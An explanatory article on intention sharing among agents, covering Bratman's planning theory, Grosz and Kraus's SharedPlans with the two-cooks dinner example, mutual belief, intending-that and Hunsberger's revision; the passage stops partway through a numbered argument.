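# Intention sharing in multi-agent reasoning: SharedPlans, intending-that and mutual belief

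## What it means for agents to share intentions

Research on multi-agent systems studies programs, robots and people that act in the same surroundings, each with its own information and aims. The study of intention sharing covers what such agents need to know about one another's aims, and what commitments they need to make, before they can do something together. One of the main formal accounts is the theory of SharedPlans, which the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed in 1990 after trying to explain how people cooperate in conversation. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) extended the theory to larger tasks and to agents who do not yet know how they will do their part. The theory describes a group's plan entirely through the beliefs and intentions of its members, without assuming a separate group mind.

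In the standard example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make the main course, and they will make dessert together. Dan decides on lasagna, and Kate considers spinach squares. Each choice is sensible on its own, but both dishes need a lasagna pan at the same time, and the cooks have only one. Neither could discover this conflict by looking only at their own plan.

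To prevent the clash, Kate needs to know that Dan has decided to make lasagna, that lasagna takes the pan, and roughly when he will use it. She does not need to know what goes into his sauce. If lasagna were only one of several dishes he would enjoy cooking, she would have little reason to leave the pan alone, so she needs to know what he intends and not only what he wishes.

### Intention as commitment

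Most of this research adopted the answer given by the philosopher Michael Bratman in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which people adopt early and fill in later. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent.

Bratman and colleagues start from the fact that thinking takes time. In decision theory, an agent compares the available actions and picks the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. A real agent needs time for that calculation, and meanwhile the world may change so much that the result no longer applies. Most AI planning programs of the period had a related weakness, because their designers assumed that the world would stay the same while the program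 planned. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent use the decisions it has already made to limit how much it still has to think about.

Suppose an agent has decided to read a certain book today. It must now decide how to get the book, either by going to the library or by buying a copy. Working out which actions would achieve something one has committed to is called means-ends reasoning. The intention to read the book prompts this reasoning and gives it a goal. If the agent chooses the bookstore, it can decide later which route to take and which credit card to use. The plan is partial at this stage, which is mostly an advantage because details worked out far ahead often go unused.

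An intention also rules out other plans, and what it rules out depends on how much detail the agent has filled in. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book in cash, but not necessarily with a plan just to buy the book, since one could use a card. Similarly, Dan can still use his pan if Kate plans only to make some appetizer, but not if she plans to make spinach squares.

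Intentions also persist. An agent that reconsidered every decision whenever it learned something new would save no effort by deciding. Bratman and colleagues want plans to resist reconsideration without being immune to it, and add that an agent can normally plan further on the assumption that it will do what it intends. Other people can rely on the same assumption. Kate can choose a dish that fits with Dan's lasagna only if he is still likely to be planning lasagna an hour from now.

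### Building agents that commit

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures represent an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. In the 1988 version by Bratman and colleagues, one component does the means-ends reasoning and proposes ways to fill gaps in the agent's current plans, while another proposes options when something in the surroundings changes. A filter then removes options that are incompatible with what the agent already intends. In deliberation, the agent weighs the remaining options against each other and adopts the best one as a new intention. The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues accept a crude one that sometimes lets a conflicting option through or blocks a compatible one.

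A second mechanism, the filter override, sets conditions under which an agent considers an option that would otherwise be ruled out as incompatible with its intentions. In one example, a repair robot called Rosie goes to fix a terminal's display by replacing the screen tube, but finds that the contrast is turned off. Turning it up is incompatible with the intention to replace the tube, but the override is triggered, so Rosie reconsiders and saves the new tube. In another scenario, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie weighs repair against replacement and correctly chooses repair, but the deliberation takes more effort than the slightly better option was worth. In a third, Rosie ignores a spare tube at the site that is slightly better than the one it brought. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether deliberating would have taken more effort than the better tube was worth.

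No setting of the override gets all such cases right. A robot that reconsiders more readily misses fewer bargains but wastes more time, so the designer has to choose the balance that suits the robot's usual work. Rosie is a thought experiment and the paper reports no trials, but working systems of this general type already existed. According to *Planning Agents*, the first implemented BDI architecture was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987.

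*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) uses a household robot called Bobby to introduce the long-standing problem of how firmly an agent should commit to its intentions. The first version of Bobby drops whatever it is doing for the latest order. It goes out for beer, turns back to mop the floor, then gets a request to clear snow off a car, and finishes nothing. The next version keeps its commitments but leaves each to the last moment, so when a bridge on the way to the grocery store is open, it cannot make dinner. The last version has orders to buy ingredients at two and cook at six. At noon it accepts three hours of cleaning from the owner's partner, which overlaps with the shopping, so again there is no dinner.

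van Zee and colleagues draw from this that a theory of intention has to say when an agent will act as well as what it is committed to, and they complain that earlier logics mostly treated intention as commitment to a goal. Their own logic attaches a time to every intended action. There is a further lesson in the last Bobby story, though it is not the one they pursue. Two people were giving orders, and a word between them would have saved the dinner.

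### Plans and recipes

To understand how a group can have a plan, it helps to first understand what it means for one agent to have one. The word "plan" can mean a set of instructions, such as a recipe, which someone can have just by owning a cookbook. It can also mean a state of mind.

Grosz and Kraus reserve the word *recipe* for the instructions. A recipe for an action α is a set of subactions β₁, …, βₙ and constraints ρ₁, …, ρₘ, such that doing the subactions under those constraints counts as doing α. For lasagna, the subactions might include making a sauce and baking the assembled dish, with the constraint that the sauce comes first. Subactions can have their own recipes, so a complete recipe is a tree whose leaves are basic-level actions, which an agent can simply perform if the circumstances allow. Agents know different recipes, and a group may have to piece one together from what its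 members know.

The state of mind needs a different sort of definition. Pollack supplied one in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), and she motivates it with a plan that cannot work. In her example, she wants to find out how Kathy is feeling. She believes Kathy is in hospital, so she plans to ring the hospital, ask for Kathy's room, and ask Kathy how she is. Kathy has already gone home, so the plan will fail. It is still Pollack's plan because she believes the steps will work and intends to take them.

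Pollack's 1986 definition has six clauses. Grosz and Kraus work from a later version with four, on which an agent has a plan to do α when it

- believes that performing certain actions βᵢ would amount to performing α;
- believes that it can perform each βᵢ;
- intends to perform each βᵢ;
- intends to do α by doing the βᵢ.

The last condition is necessary. Suppose Kate intends to run the mixer, knows she can, and believes that running it will wake the baby. She meets the first three conditions for a plan to wake the baby, but she has no such plan because she does not intend to wake the baby by running the mixer.

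This definition helps other agents see where someone's plan can go wrong. In one of Pollack's examples, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. There may be no such setting, in which case the user has a false belief about what he can do. Or the setting may exist, but Tom may be the system manager, to whom file permissions do not apply. The user can then set the permissions as he intends, and Tom will still be able to read the file. The two cases call for different answers. Earlier programs for inferring people's plans assumed that the person and the program had identical beliefs about how actions work, so they could not represent either mistake. Pollack built a small demonstration system, SPIRIT, which answered questions about computer mail without making that assumption.

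An agent that wants to help another agent, or just predict its actions, needs to know the other's intentions and have some understanding of the beliefs that connect them.

The definition assumes that the agent already has a complete recipe, a limitation that Grosz and Kraus set out to remove. Under this definition, Kate has no plan to make mushroom puffs until she has found out how to make them, but few real cooks or robots start with a complete recipe. In the revised account, she can intend to make the puffs while her recipe is partial or even empty, as long as she has a way to find a complete one (such as ringing her mother or looking in a cookbook) and is committed to doing so. Grosz and Kraus still require an agent to believe it will succeed in anything it intends to do, which they concede is too strong. Requiring only that success be likely enough would be more realistic, but they had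 found no suitable computational model of that requirement.

### Mutual belief

Two cooks may each know the other's plan and still be unsure what the other knows. This uncertainty matters once they depend on each other, so theories of group action use mutual belief, which is stronger than agreement in belief. A group has mutual belief in *p* when everyone believes *p* (written E*p*), everyone believes that everyone believes *p* (EE*p*), and so on without end.

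In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall show how the second level can fail while the first holds. Their example is about knowledge, but it works for belief too. Ann and Bob read the early edition of the newspaper together and talk about the film showing that night, *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects the title to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Later Ann picks up the same paper, sees the correction and recognises Bob's circle. She realises that Bob has no way of knowing she has seen it.

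Both now believe that the film is *Monkey Business*, so the first level holds. Ann believes that Bob believes it, but Bob does not believe that Ann believes it, so the second level fails. If Ann asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing tonight, he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*, even though they agree about which film is showing.

The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Dan changes his mind about the lasagna and leaves Kate a note saying the pan is free. She reads it, but he doesn't know that she has. Both believe the pan is free, yet Dan cannot count on her using it.

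Higher levels can fail in the same way, as Clark and Marshall show with increasingly complicated examples involving a newspaper. A shorter definition is that Ann and Bob both know that *p* and also know this very statement. It replaces the endless list with one sentence, but as Clark and Marshall point out, it leaves just as many levels to check. Theories of joint intention have to address whether agents with finite time can reach mutual belief at all.

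### Avoiding conflict, coordinating and collaborating

Suppose Kate and Dan are flatmates, each cooking for their own guests. If they have two pans, they avoid conflict without thinking about each other. If they have only one, and agree that Dan will use it until seven and Kate afterwards, they are coordinating, because each adjusts to the other. They are still not making dinner together. If Dan's lasagna burns, Kate may be sorry, but she hasn't failed at anything she set out to do.

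Grosz and Kraus define collaboration as a special type of coordinated activity in which the participants work jointly on a task or towards a shared goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes make a similar distinction in *On Acting Together* (1990). They hold that simultaneous and coordinated individual actions are not enough for a joint action, because team members must also be aware of, and care about, the state of the group's effort as a whole.

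This is why Grosz and Kraus hold that avoiding conflict is necessary for collaboration but not sufficient. Two cooks who keep taking the same pan will not produce a meal. Collaborators must therefore be able to avoid conflict, though they may still get in each other's way now and then. But Kate and Dan could keep out of each other's way all evening and never make the dessert. To make it together, they have to settle on a recipe, decide who will do which part, and both know what they have settled. Checking their plans for clashes will not produce these decisions, because they have no plans for the dessert until they decide.

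Grosz and Kraus think that two individual plans put side by side do not add up to a shared plan, and they conclude that the ability to collaborate has to be designed into an agent from the start. By the time *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* was published, researchers generally agreed that a group's plan is more than the sum of its members' plans, but not on what else it includes. Pollack's definition of a plan suggests what may be missing, because every intention in it is an intention to do something oneself. Kate can intend to make the appetizer and believe that Dan will make the lasagna, but under this definition she cannot be committed to his succeeding.

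## Two cooks making dinner: what a SharedPlan contains

The idea of a SharedPlan came out of research on conversation. In *Plans for Discourse*, a report that became their 1990 book chapter, Grosz and Sidner (1988) criticised earlier dialogue programs for what they called the master/slave assumption, in which one agent had desires and spoke, while the other worked out what the speaker wanted and was ready to provide it. The designers also assumed that the hearer's knowledge of actions was complete and correct. When people talk their way through a task, usually both have aims, each knows things the other doesn't, and either can be wrong. Grosz and Sidner therefore modelled a plan that the two speakers share. The speakers' joint goals could require simultaneous, conjoined or sequential actions by both agents. Grosz and Sidner also added a type of plan for cases where two agents communicate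 but only one acts.

Lochbaum, Grosz and Sidner (1990), in *Models of Plans to Support Communication*, revised the definition and set it out in six clauses, which come down to four requirements. Two agents have a SharedPlan to do A when

- they mutually believe that certain acts make up a recipe for A;
- they mutually believe that each act's agent is able to perform it;
- each agent intends to perform its own acts, and intends them as contributions to A;
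- they mutually believe that they have these intentions.

The original definition did not mention recipes and treated "contributing" only informally. In the revised version, an agent can know that one act contributes to another without knowing how. For example, Jack believes he must find the drain plug on his oil pan to replace his oil filter, because a friend told him so. He doesn't know how the plug is related to the filter, but he can still intend to find the plug as a contribution to replacing the filter.

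### What was wrong with the early version

Grosz and Kraus found three faults in the original SharedPlan model when they and others tried to apply it to dialogues and larger tasks. All three can be seen in the example of Kate and Dan making dinner.

The early definition assigned every act in the recipe to a single agent, so it could not cover "make the dessert", which Kate and Dan do together. Listing the dessert's steps directly in the dinner recipe, next to the appetizer and the lasagna, would avoid this problem. But then Kate and Dan could not agree to make a dessert together and leave the details for later, as most people would.

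Grosz and Sidner's definition, like Pollack's, also did not commit either cook to the other's success. They had meant the last clause, on contributing, to supply this commitment. Grosz and Kraus reply that the clause seemed to work only because the original examples had a single level of subactions.

The third fault concerned incomplete recipes. An unfinished plan was called a SharedPlan*, but nobody had specified it in detail. Lochbaum and colleagues applied the term to agents who held some of the required beliefs and intentions, and even to agents who merely shared a desire to reach a SharedPlan. That usage is too loose for a designer to work out what two agents with a partial plan should do next.

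The conference paper *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities* (Grosz and Kraus, 1993) had already allowed group actions to contain smaller group actions and added the possibility of hiring someone outside the group. The 1996 version kept both and specified in detail what agents believe and intend while their plans are incomplete.

### Three components

According to Grosz and Kraus, a group with a collaborative plan for an action has

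1. mutual belief in a recipe for the action, which may be partial;
2. individual intentions that the group do the action, and that the partners succeed in the subactions identified so far;
3. individual or collaborative plans for the subactions.

In their worked example, Kate and Dan settle their plan at 5:00 p.m. on 8 May. They will cook at Dan's house from 7:00 to 9:00 because both want to entertain their friends Joan and Max. The recipe for dinner has three subactions: Kate makes the appetizer from 7:00 to 7:30, Dan makes the main course, a lasagna, from 7:30 to 8:00, and they both make the dessert from 8:00 to 9:00. The times are there only to fill in the formulas. The recipe has one constraint, that Dan's kitchen be clean, and the occasion adds another, that they make the dinner indoors.

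The cooks need not have the same reason for making dinner. Kate might do it because she is hungry and Dan because he wants company. Each individually intends that the two of them make dinner together.

The second component adds the kind of intention missing from Pollack's definition. Dan cannot intend *to* make Kate's appetizer, but he can intend *that* she be able to make it. Grosz and Kraus write intending-to as Int.To and intending-that as Int.Th, which they characterise by axioms instead of defining.

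### What it takes to intend an action

The definition of Int.To depends on how complicated the action is. To intend a basic-level action, the agent must believe it can execute the action and must be committed to doing so.

Most of what happens in a kitchen is more complex. An agent G intends to do a complex action α when one of two things is true:

- G has a full individual plan (FIP) for α;
- G has a partial individual plan (PIP) for α, and a full individual plan for completing it.

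To have a full individual plan for α, G must have a particular recipe that it believes is a recipe for α. It must also intend to do each subaction or to get someone else to do it. If a subaction is complex, G needs a full individual plan for that too, and so on down to the basic-level actions. Kate has a full plan for mushroom puffs only when she has worked out every step in this much detail.

If intending required that much, almost nobody would intend to cook anything. Under the second option, Kate can intend to make the puffs before she has a recipe.

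Kate's plan for completing the plan must be full. If it could be partial, she would need a plan for completing *that* plan, which could also be partial, and she might never be committed to actually thinking about puffs. Grosz and Kraus considered letting the regress run for one more step, but this would have required a special, stronger notion of intention, for no gain. Their requirement is weaker than it looks, because "completing the plan" can be a very general procedure that includes comparing several options. In effect, Kate must be committed to using one of the methods she has for working things out.

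Every intention also has a context, which records the constraints on the action and the reason for doing it. Kate intends to make the puffs as part of making dinner. If the puffs collapse, she can tell from the context that they were meant as an appetizer and that something else might do instead.

### Being able to do it

Each cook also needs beliefs about what the other can do. Grosz and Kraus express these with a predicate CBA, for "can bring about". Leaving out times, CBA(G, α, R, Θ) means that agent G can do α by recipe R under the constraints Θ. It holds in two cases:

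- α is basic-level, and G is able to execute it under Θ;
- α is complex, R is a recipe for α, and for every subaction βᵢ in R, G can either bring about βᵢ by some recipe or contract it out, under Θ together with the constraints in R.

Constraints therefore accumulate as actions are broken down into subactions. Suppose Dan wants to know whether he can make his own tomato sauce. Dinner has to be ready by seven, the sauce needs an hour in the pressure cooker, and the cooker is in use until half past six. CBA is false for tonight, although he could make this sauce on any other evening.

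The corresponding predicate for groups is CBAG, "can bring about group". A group can bring about α by recipe R if each single-agent subaction has a member who can do it and each multi-agent subaction has a subgroup that can. The group may also contract a subaction out. The definition applies CBAG again to the subgroups, so a group may be able to do something that none of its members could do alone.

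Both predicates describe matters from the point of view of someone who knows all the recipes. Cooks are not in that position, so the definitions of plans place CBA and CBAG inside beliefs or intentions. It then makes a large difference where the phrase "there is a recipe" stands:

- ∃R Bel(Kate, CBA(Kate, appetizer, R)): there is a recipe that Kate believes she can use.
- Bel(Dan, ∃R CBA(Kate, appetizer, R)): Dan believes that there is some recipe Kate can use.

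In the first formula, Kate has a specific recipe in mind. In the second, Dan believes that she can make an appetizer but doesn't know how, like most people who share a kitchen. The difference is the same as that between suspecting your neighbour of stealing your bicycle and being sure that somebody stole it.

When Kate has a full plan, her belief is a little more complicated than the first formula because she needs to have a particular recipe in mind at every level, though that recipe may be wrong. Grosz and Kraus define a separate predicate for this belief, BCBA ("believes can bring about"), and prove that anyone with a full individual plan has such a belief.

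### Paying someone else

Suppose Dan decides it would be more efficient to get Tony to make the noodles, and offers him an evening of child care in exchange. Tony is not one of the people making dinner, and Grosz and Kraus want to distinguish his position from Kate's.

To contract out a subaction β, an agent must find some other action γ that would get the contractor to do β. Here β is making the noodles and γ is striking the bargain. Dan's full plan for the lasagna then requires that

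- he believe that doing γ will get Tony to do β;
- he intend to do γ, with a full individual plan for it if it is complex;
- he intend that Tony be able to do β.

The belief in the first line uses a predicate GTD, "get to do". If GTD holds, then once Dan has done γ, Tony will intend to make the noodles and will have a recipe he can use to make them. This would leave Tony little choice, but the predicate occurs only inside Dan's beliefs. Dan's plan therefore depends on his believing that the offer will work, and he may be mistaken. Dan's plan can also be full while Tony's is still partial, since Dan doesn't control how Tony plans his work.

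The intention that Tony be able to do the job rules out some conflicting plans. In another of the paper's examples, Kate pays someone to change the oil in her car. She should not plan to have him do it on Monday afternoon and also plan to drive the car to a meeting then.

The same does not hold in the other direction. Tony need not care whether the lasagna turns out well, or even know that Dan is making one. If Dan pays his son five dollars to chop the onions, the boy chops them for the money. Kate, by contrast, chops her mushrooms as part of making dinner and intends that Dan succeed with his course. Contracting and collaboration can divide the work in exactly the same way, and differ only in what the participants are committed to.

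A group can contract out work too, as when Kate and Dan renovate a house and hire someone to refinish the floors. One member or a subgroup may do the hiring, and the contractor may be a person or a team. All the members, including those who had no part in the hiring, must intend that the contractor be able to do the job.

### The full SharedPlan, clause by clause

A group has a full SharedPlan (FSP) when it has settled everything, down to the basic-level actions. Grosz and Kraus define an FSP for a group GR and an action α in four parts, numbered from zero.

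**(0) Commitment to the whole.** The members mutually believe that each of them intends that the group do α. Kate intends that she and Dan make dinner, Dan intends the same, and they mutually believe both facts. Under one of the axioms, agents have any intention-that they believe they have, so this clause implies the intentions as well as the beliefs.

**(1) The recipe.** The members mutually believe that a particular recipe R is a recipe for α. Kate and Dan must agree that dinner consists of these three courses in a clean kitchen. This condition does not require them to agree on how to make each course.

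**(2) Subactions within the group.** If a subaction β belongs to a single member G, then

- G intends to do β, and the group mutually believes this;
- if β is complex, G has a full individual plan for it, using some particular recipe;
- the group mutually believes that there is a recipe by which G can do β and for which G has a full individual plan;
- the group mutually believes that all the *other* members intend that G be able to do β.

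(If β is basic-level there is no recipe to speak of, and the group only has to believe that G can do it.)

If β belongs to a subgroup instead, the subgroup must have a full SharedPlan for β. The whole group mutually believes that there is some recipe for β that the subgroup can carry out and has a full SharedPlan for. The members outside the subgroup intend that the subgroup be able to do β, and the whole group mutually believes that they intend this.

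**(3) Subactions for outsiders.** The group contracts these out, on the terms already described.

The third line under (2) contains the rule about recipes. Dan does not need to know how to make mushroom puffs, but he must believe both that Kate can make the appetizer by some recipe and that she has a recipe she thinks she can carry out. Neither belief implies the other. Dan might think that Kate can make the puffs but lacks confidence, or he might see that she is confident but suspect that her recipe won't work. In either case they do not have a full SharedPlan, even if the puffs would have turned out well. They can also have a full SharedPlan and make a bad dinner, since the definition requires only beliefs about the recipes.

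The definition is recursive, so to make the dessert Kate and Dan need another full SharedPlan, with its own recipe that they both agree on. In the paper's illustration, Dan prepares the egg whites, chops the nuts and whips the cream for the icing of a cake. He intends to do these things, and Kate intends that he be able to do them. Only individuals have intentions, so the dessert plan consists of Kate's intentions, Dan's intentions and their mutual beliefs, with no separate intention belonging to the pair.

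In this example the subgroup is the whole group. If Joan had come early and joined the group to make a salad, Kate and Dan would still need to know the dessert recipe. Joan would only have to share the belief that they have a recipe that will work, and intend that they be able to use it.

The table shows what the full plan requires of Kate and Dan for each course.

| | Who intends to do it | Who must know the recipe | Who intends that someone succeed | What both mutually believe, besides these intentions |
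|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appetizer | Kate | Kate, in full detail | Dan intends that Kate be able to make it | Kate can make it by some recipe and has a full plan for doing so |
| Lasagna | Dan | Dan, in full detail, apart from anything he contracts out | Kate intends that Dan be able to make it | Dan can make it by some recipe and has a full plan for doing so |
| Dessert | Each intends to do his or her own steps | Both know what the steps are, and whoever does a step knows how | Each intends that they make the dessert together, and that the other be able to do his or her steps | They can make it together and have a full SharedPlan for it |
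| Dinner as a whole | Nobody, as a single action | Both know the three courses and the constraint on the kitchen | Each intends that they make dinner together | These three courses amount to making dinner |

Neither Dan nor Kate could write down the whole recipe tree for dinner. Grosz and Kraus conclude that the group has a SharedPlan although no single member does. "SharedPlan" is an abbreviation for the collection of attitudes in the table, so Grosz and Kraus do not need the "we-intention" that the philosopher John Searle introduced to explain collective action. As a result, each agent has its own internal name for the plan, so a designer has to give the agents a way to refer to it when they talk to each other.

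### Plans that are still partial

At five o'clock Kate and Dan are unlikely to meet all of these conditions. Grosz and Kraus expect that a group will usually have a full SharedPlan only after it has carried out some of the plan. The full definition is mainly a test for when agents can stop planning.

The easiest example to begin with has one agent. Kate buys an unassembled bicycle with instructions. At first, she believes that the instructions are complete, that she can read them, and that she will be able to do each step or get someone else to do it. These beliefs are enough for a partial individual plan. As she reads, she forms *potential* intentions to do the steps, which she has yet to check against her other commitments. She then decides to attach the front fork and wheels herself and to pay Dan to fit and lubricate the chain. She now intends to pay Dan and intends that he be able to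 do his part, but still has only potential intentions about the details of the frame.

Someone can have a partial plan without the corresponding intention. Dan may know a recipe for lasagna and have potential intentions to carry out its steps, without having committed to working out the rest of the plan. He is only considering making lasagna, so Kate would be unwise to rely on it.

A SharedPlan (SP) in general is either a full SharedPlan, or a partial SharedPlan (PSP) together with a full SharedPlan for completing it. The members of a group with a partial SharedPlan must already have the commitment to the whole in clause (0). The plan can then be incomplete in four ways:

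- the group knows only part of the recipe, or none of it, but has a full SharedPlan for finding the rest;
- a member or subgroup has taken on a subaction with only a partial plan for it;
- the group has decided to contract out a subaction but has only a partial plan for doing so;
- the group has not yet decided who will do a subaction.

When nobody has taken on a subaction, the members must at least mutually believe that one of them or a subgroup could do it, or that they could contract it out. They must also be considering whether to commit to its getting done. If Kate and Dan have agreed on a cake but not on who will whip the cream, each has a potential intention that one of them whip it or that they find someone who will.

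Two processes turn a partial plan into a full one. The first is selecting a recipe, in which the agent or group extends a partial recipe towards a complete one. An individual can remember a recipe, look one up, ask somebody, or construct one from scratch. A group can do the same, but must also choose between competing proposals or combine what its members know. Kate might have a recipe for dinner that works only if Dan agrees to do certain things.

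Elaborating the plan means finding someone to do each subaction and making sure that they are committed and able. For the cream, Kate and Dan each check the potential intention that somebody whip it against their other intentions, then adopt it as an actual intention. Each must then consider anything that might help get the cream whipped, such as doing it or persuading the other to. If Dan considers doing it, he checks this against everything else he intends, forms at least a partial plan for it, and commits himself to completing that plan. Kate adopts the intention that he be able to whip the cream. Finally, they have to tell each other enough that they mutually believe all of this. People do this in a few seconds by saying "I'll do the cream" and "OK", but a designer of artificial agents has to provide for every step.

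A SharedPlan can also become more partial. If Dan finds that he has no time for the cream after all, that subaction becomes unassigned again, and the group may then have to look for a different recipe.

The requirement on finding recipes is the most demanding part of this account. Two people who agree to cook together but have no agreed way of choosing what to cook do not yet have even a partial SharedPlan. Grosz and Kraus accept this. They hold that a group must have agreed on certain decision procedures before it can have a plan at all, although these may be very general and may include ways of agreeing on how to choose. This seems right for artificial agents, because a program without such a procedure would stop. It fits people less well, because friends often start on a joint project and find out how they make decisions by making some. Grosz and Kraus say their account is normative and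 do not claim that it fully describes how people collaborate.

### What the theory leaves to others

Grosz and Kraus attribute the length of their definitions to the combination of partial knowledge with actions that have many levels. Without these two features, a single predicate for ability would have been enough. Instead, they need CBA and CBAG for the plan definitions, and four more predicates to describe what agents believe about their abilities when their plans are full or partial.

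The formulas are meant as a specification for people who design agents, not as input to a theorem-proving program. A designer can learn from them what the agents have to establish for themselves, what they have to tell each other, and when their plan is complete. The theory had already guided the design of a dialogue system in this way. But the specification leaves a great deal open, including how groups reach a consensus and how agents decide between conflicting intentions, and it treats commitment as a primitive notion. If agents built to this specification collaborated badly, the fault might well lie in the parts that the programmers had to supply.

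Grosz and Kraus also did not prove that their logic is sound or complete. They intended it to be interpreted using possible worlds, each with its own course of events over time. A soundness proof would show that the axioms hold in every model of the appropriate kind, and a completeness proof would show that whatever holds in all those models follows from the axioms. Both proofs need a full set of constraints on how the possible worlds relate to one another, which Grosz and Kraus left for further study. A soundness proof would have given some assurance that the axioms for belief and intention can all be true together.

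The requirement that agents believe they *will* succeed, which Grosz and Kraus concede is too strong, also affects the partners in a SharedPlan. Dan must believe outright that Kate can make the appetizer, so if he has even a little doubt about her pastry, they don't have a full plan. It is also not clear how to replace certainty with a threshold of likelihood when actions have many levels. If a recipe has twenty steps and Kate has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, her chance of completing all twenty is about 36 percent. Her chance of success could therefore meet the threshold at every step but fall below it for the whole dish.

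### Hunsberger's simpler version

A different problem arises in reasoning about agents that have SharedPlans. If Kate and Dan mutually believe that they have one, the original definitions make it hard to determine whether they are right, because they rely heavily on phrases such as "there is a recipe" and "there is a plan". Kate can believe that some recipe works without there being a particular recipe that she believes works. An argument that starts from the agents' beliefs therefore tends not to establish whether they actually have a SharedPlan.

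Hunsberger's *Making SharedPlans More Concise and Easier to Reason About* replaces most of these phrases with an explicit record of the group's choices, in the form of a tree with a node for every action identified so far. Each node shows whether the action is basic or complex and whether the group has assigned it to anyone. In the tree for dinner, the appetizer node has Kate's name on it, and the node for whipping the cream has no name if nobody has agreed to do it. In a full plan, every action in the tree has someone to do it.

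Hunsberger also stops treating individual plans as a separate kind. Kate's plan for the appetizer becomes a SharedPlan whose group has one member. This removes the need for separate definitions of full and partial individual plans, and the remaining single-agent definitions of intention and ability only have to cover basic actions. The number of main notions for intending, planning and being able falls from the original eight to six.

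He then proves theorems about when a group's beliefs about its plan are reliable. The central theorem, on full SharedPlans, assumes that the members know the top level of their tree and that whoever is working on a complex subaction knows the part of the tree below it. This requires, for example, that they be right if they mutually believe that no action remains unassigned. Under these assumptions, the group has a full SharedPlan if the whole group mutually believes that the top level meets the conditions for one and each subgroup mutually believes the same of its own part. The conclusion holds even if Kate knows nothing about what goes into the lasagna.

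Another theorem derives the belief from the plan. If the top level meets the conditions, and the members have slightly different knowledge of the tree, then they mutually believe that some full SharedPlan exists, though they may not know its lower levels. A designer can use the theorems to identify which beliefs agents have to establish with each other and which they can safely leave to whoever is doing the work.

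Hunsberger says the new definitions are no less expressive than the old ones, but they are not an exact translation. In the 1996 version, members with a partial plan must mutually believe that Dan can do what he has taken on. In Hunsberger's, they need only intend that this come to be mutually believed, which better suits a group that is still talking things over. For an unassigned action, he requires a full SharedPlan for choosing who will do it, where Grosz and Kraus used potential intentions. He also omits contracting, times and constraints to keep the presentation simple, so his theorems do not cover Tony's noodles or whether the sauce will be ready by seven.

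## One lasagna pan: how intending-that prevents conflicts and prompts help

Kate will take no part in making the lasagna, but under a SharedPlan she still intends that Dan be able to make it. Grosz and Kraus characterise intending-that only by axioms, so the attitude amounts to whatever the axioms lead an agent to do or avoid.

### Why intending-that is not a plan to act

The object of an intention-to is an action, and the object of an intention-that is a proposition. An agent with either kind of intention cannot knowingly adopt another intention that conflicts with it, and must respect it when revising a failed plan.

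Intending-to and intending-that differ in how much thinking and acting they demand. Kate's intention to make mushroom puffs commits her to working out how and, at some point, to making them. Her intention that Dan be able to whip the cream for the dessert doesn't directly commit her to planning or doing the whipping. Instead, as Grosz and Kraus describe it, she avoids giving Dan more to do that evening, for example by not asking him to plant the vegetable garden when he is supposed to be icing a cake. She leaves the mixer free when he needs it, and if his egg whites won't whip, she talks the problem over with him. Otherwise she doesn't think about how to whip cream or chop nuts. Dan has to reconcile his own intentions, such as whether to work on the cake or watch the evening news.

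The second operator is needed because an agent can intend that *p* without intending to do Achieve(*p*), the action of bringing *p* about. Grosz and Kraus give two reasons for this. Kate may be unable to do any means-ends reasoning about achieving *p*, perhaps because she has no idea what goes into a lasagna. Or there may be no action she could perform that would bring *p* about. In either case she could not intend to achieve *p*, since agents can intend to do only what they believe they will succeed in doing. If intending-to were the only operator, Kate would then have no intention concerning Dan's lasagna, and nothing would stop her from taking his pan.

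The entailment would also mean that agents save no planning by dividing a job. If ten agents divided a job into ten parts, each would still have to work out how to get all ten done.

### Three kinds of conflict

Grosz and Kraus use a predicate, CONF, for pairs that cannot go together. It covers three kinds of case.

- **Two actions by the same agent.** There is no pair of recipes by which G can do both α and β: ¬∃R, R′ [CBA(G, α, R) ∧ CBA(G, β, R′)]. Doing one may make the other impossible, or their constraints may clash. Kate cannot make spinach squares and a small lasagna of her own in the same pan at the same time.
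- **An action and a proposition.** Either G's doing α would make *p* false, or *p*'s being true would leave G with no way of doing α. If Kate and Dan are making dinner at eight, she cannot be playing basketball at eight.
- **Two propositions that cannot both hold.** The pan cannot be clean and empty while the lasagna ingredients are in it.

Axiom A1 then says that no agent knowingly holds conflicting intentions. In compressed form:

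Bel(G, CONF(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ ¬[Int(G, *x*) ∧ Int(G, *y*)]

Here Int stands for Int.To when its object is an action and for Int.Th when its object is a proposition. The axiom therefore applies to two intentions-to, two intentions-that, or one of each.

Grosz and Kraus illustrate the first kind of conflict with Dan's lasagna and Kate's spinach squares, but the example doesn't quite fit their definition, which requires both actions to have the same agent. For Kate, the conflict is of the second kind, between an action and a proposition. She intends to make spinach squares, and she also intends that Dan be able to make lasagna. The conflict between two people therefore becomes a conflict between two of Kate's intentions. Any agent that keeps its own intentions consistent can handle this conflict without a separate mechanism for other people's plans.

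### Giving up the spinach squares

The pan example works only if every recipe for lasagna or spinach squares requires the pan, and the dishes need it at the same time. In the worked example's timetable, Kate finishes her appetizer at half past seven, just as Dan starts on the lasagna, so she could perhaps wash the pan and hand it over. The reasoning below assumes instead that the times overlap.

1. Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she looks for a way to do it. Spinach squares occur to her, and she forms a *potential* intention to make them.
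2. She already intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna.
3. She knows that both dishes need the pan, so she believes that if she makes the squares, Dan will be unable to make the lasagna.
4. By A1, she cannot intend to make the squares and also keep her intention about Dan.
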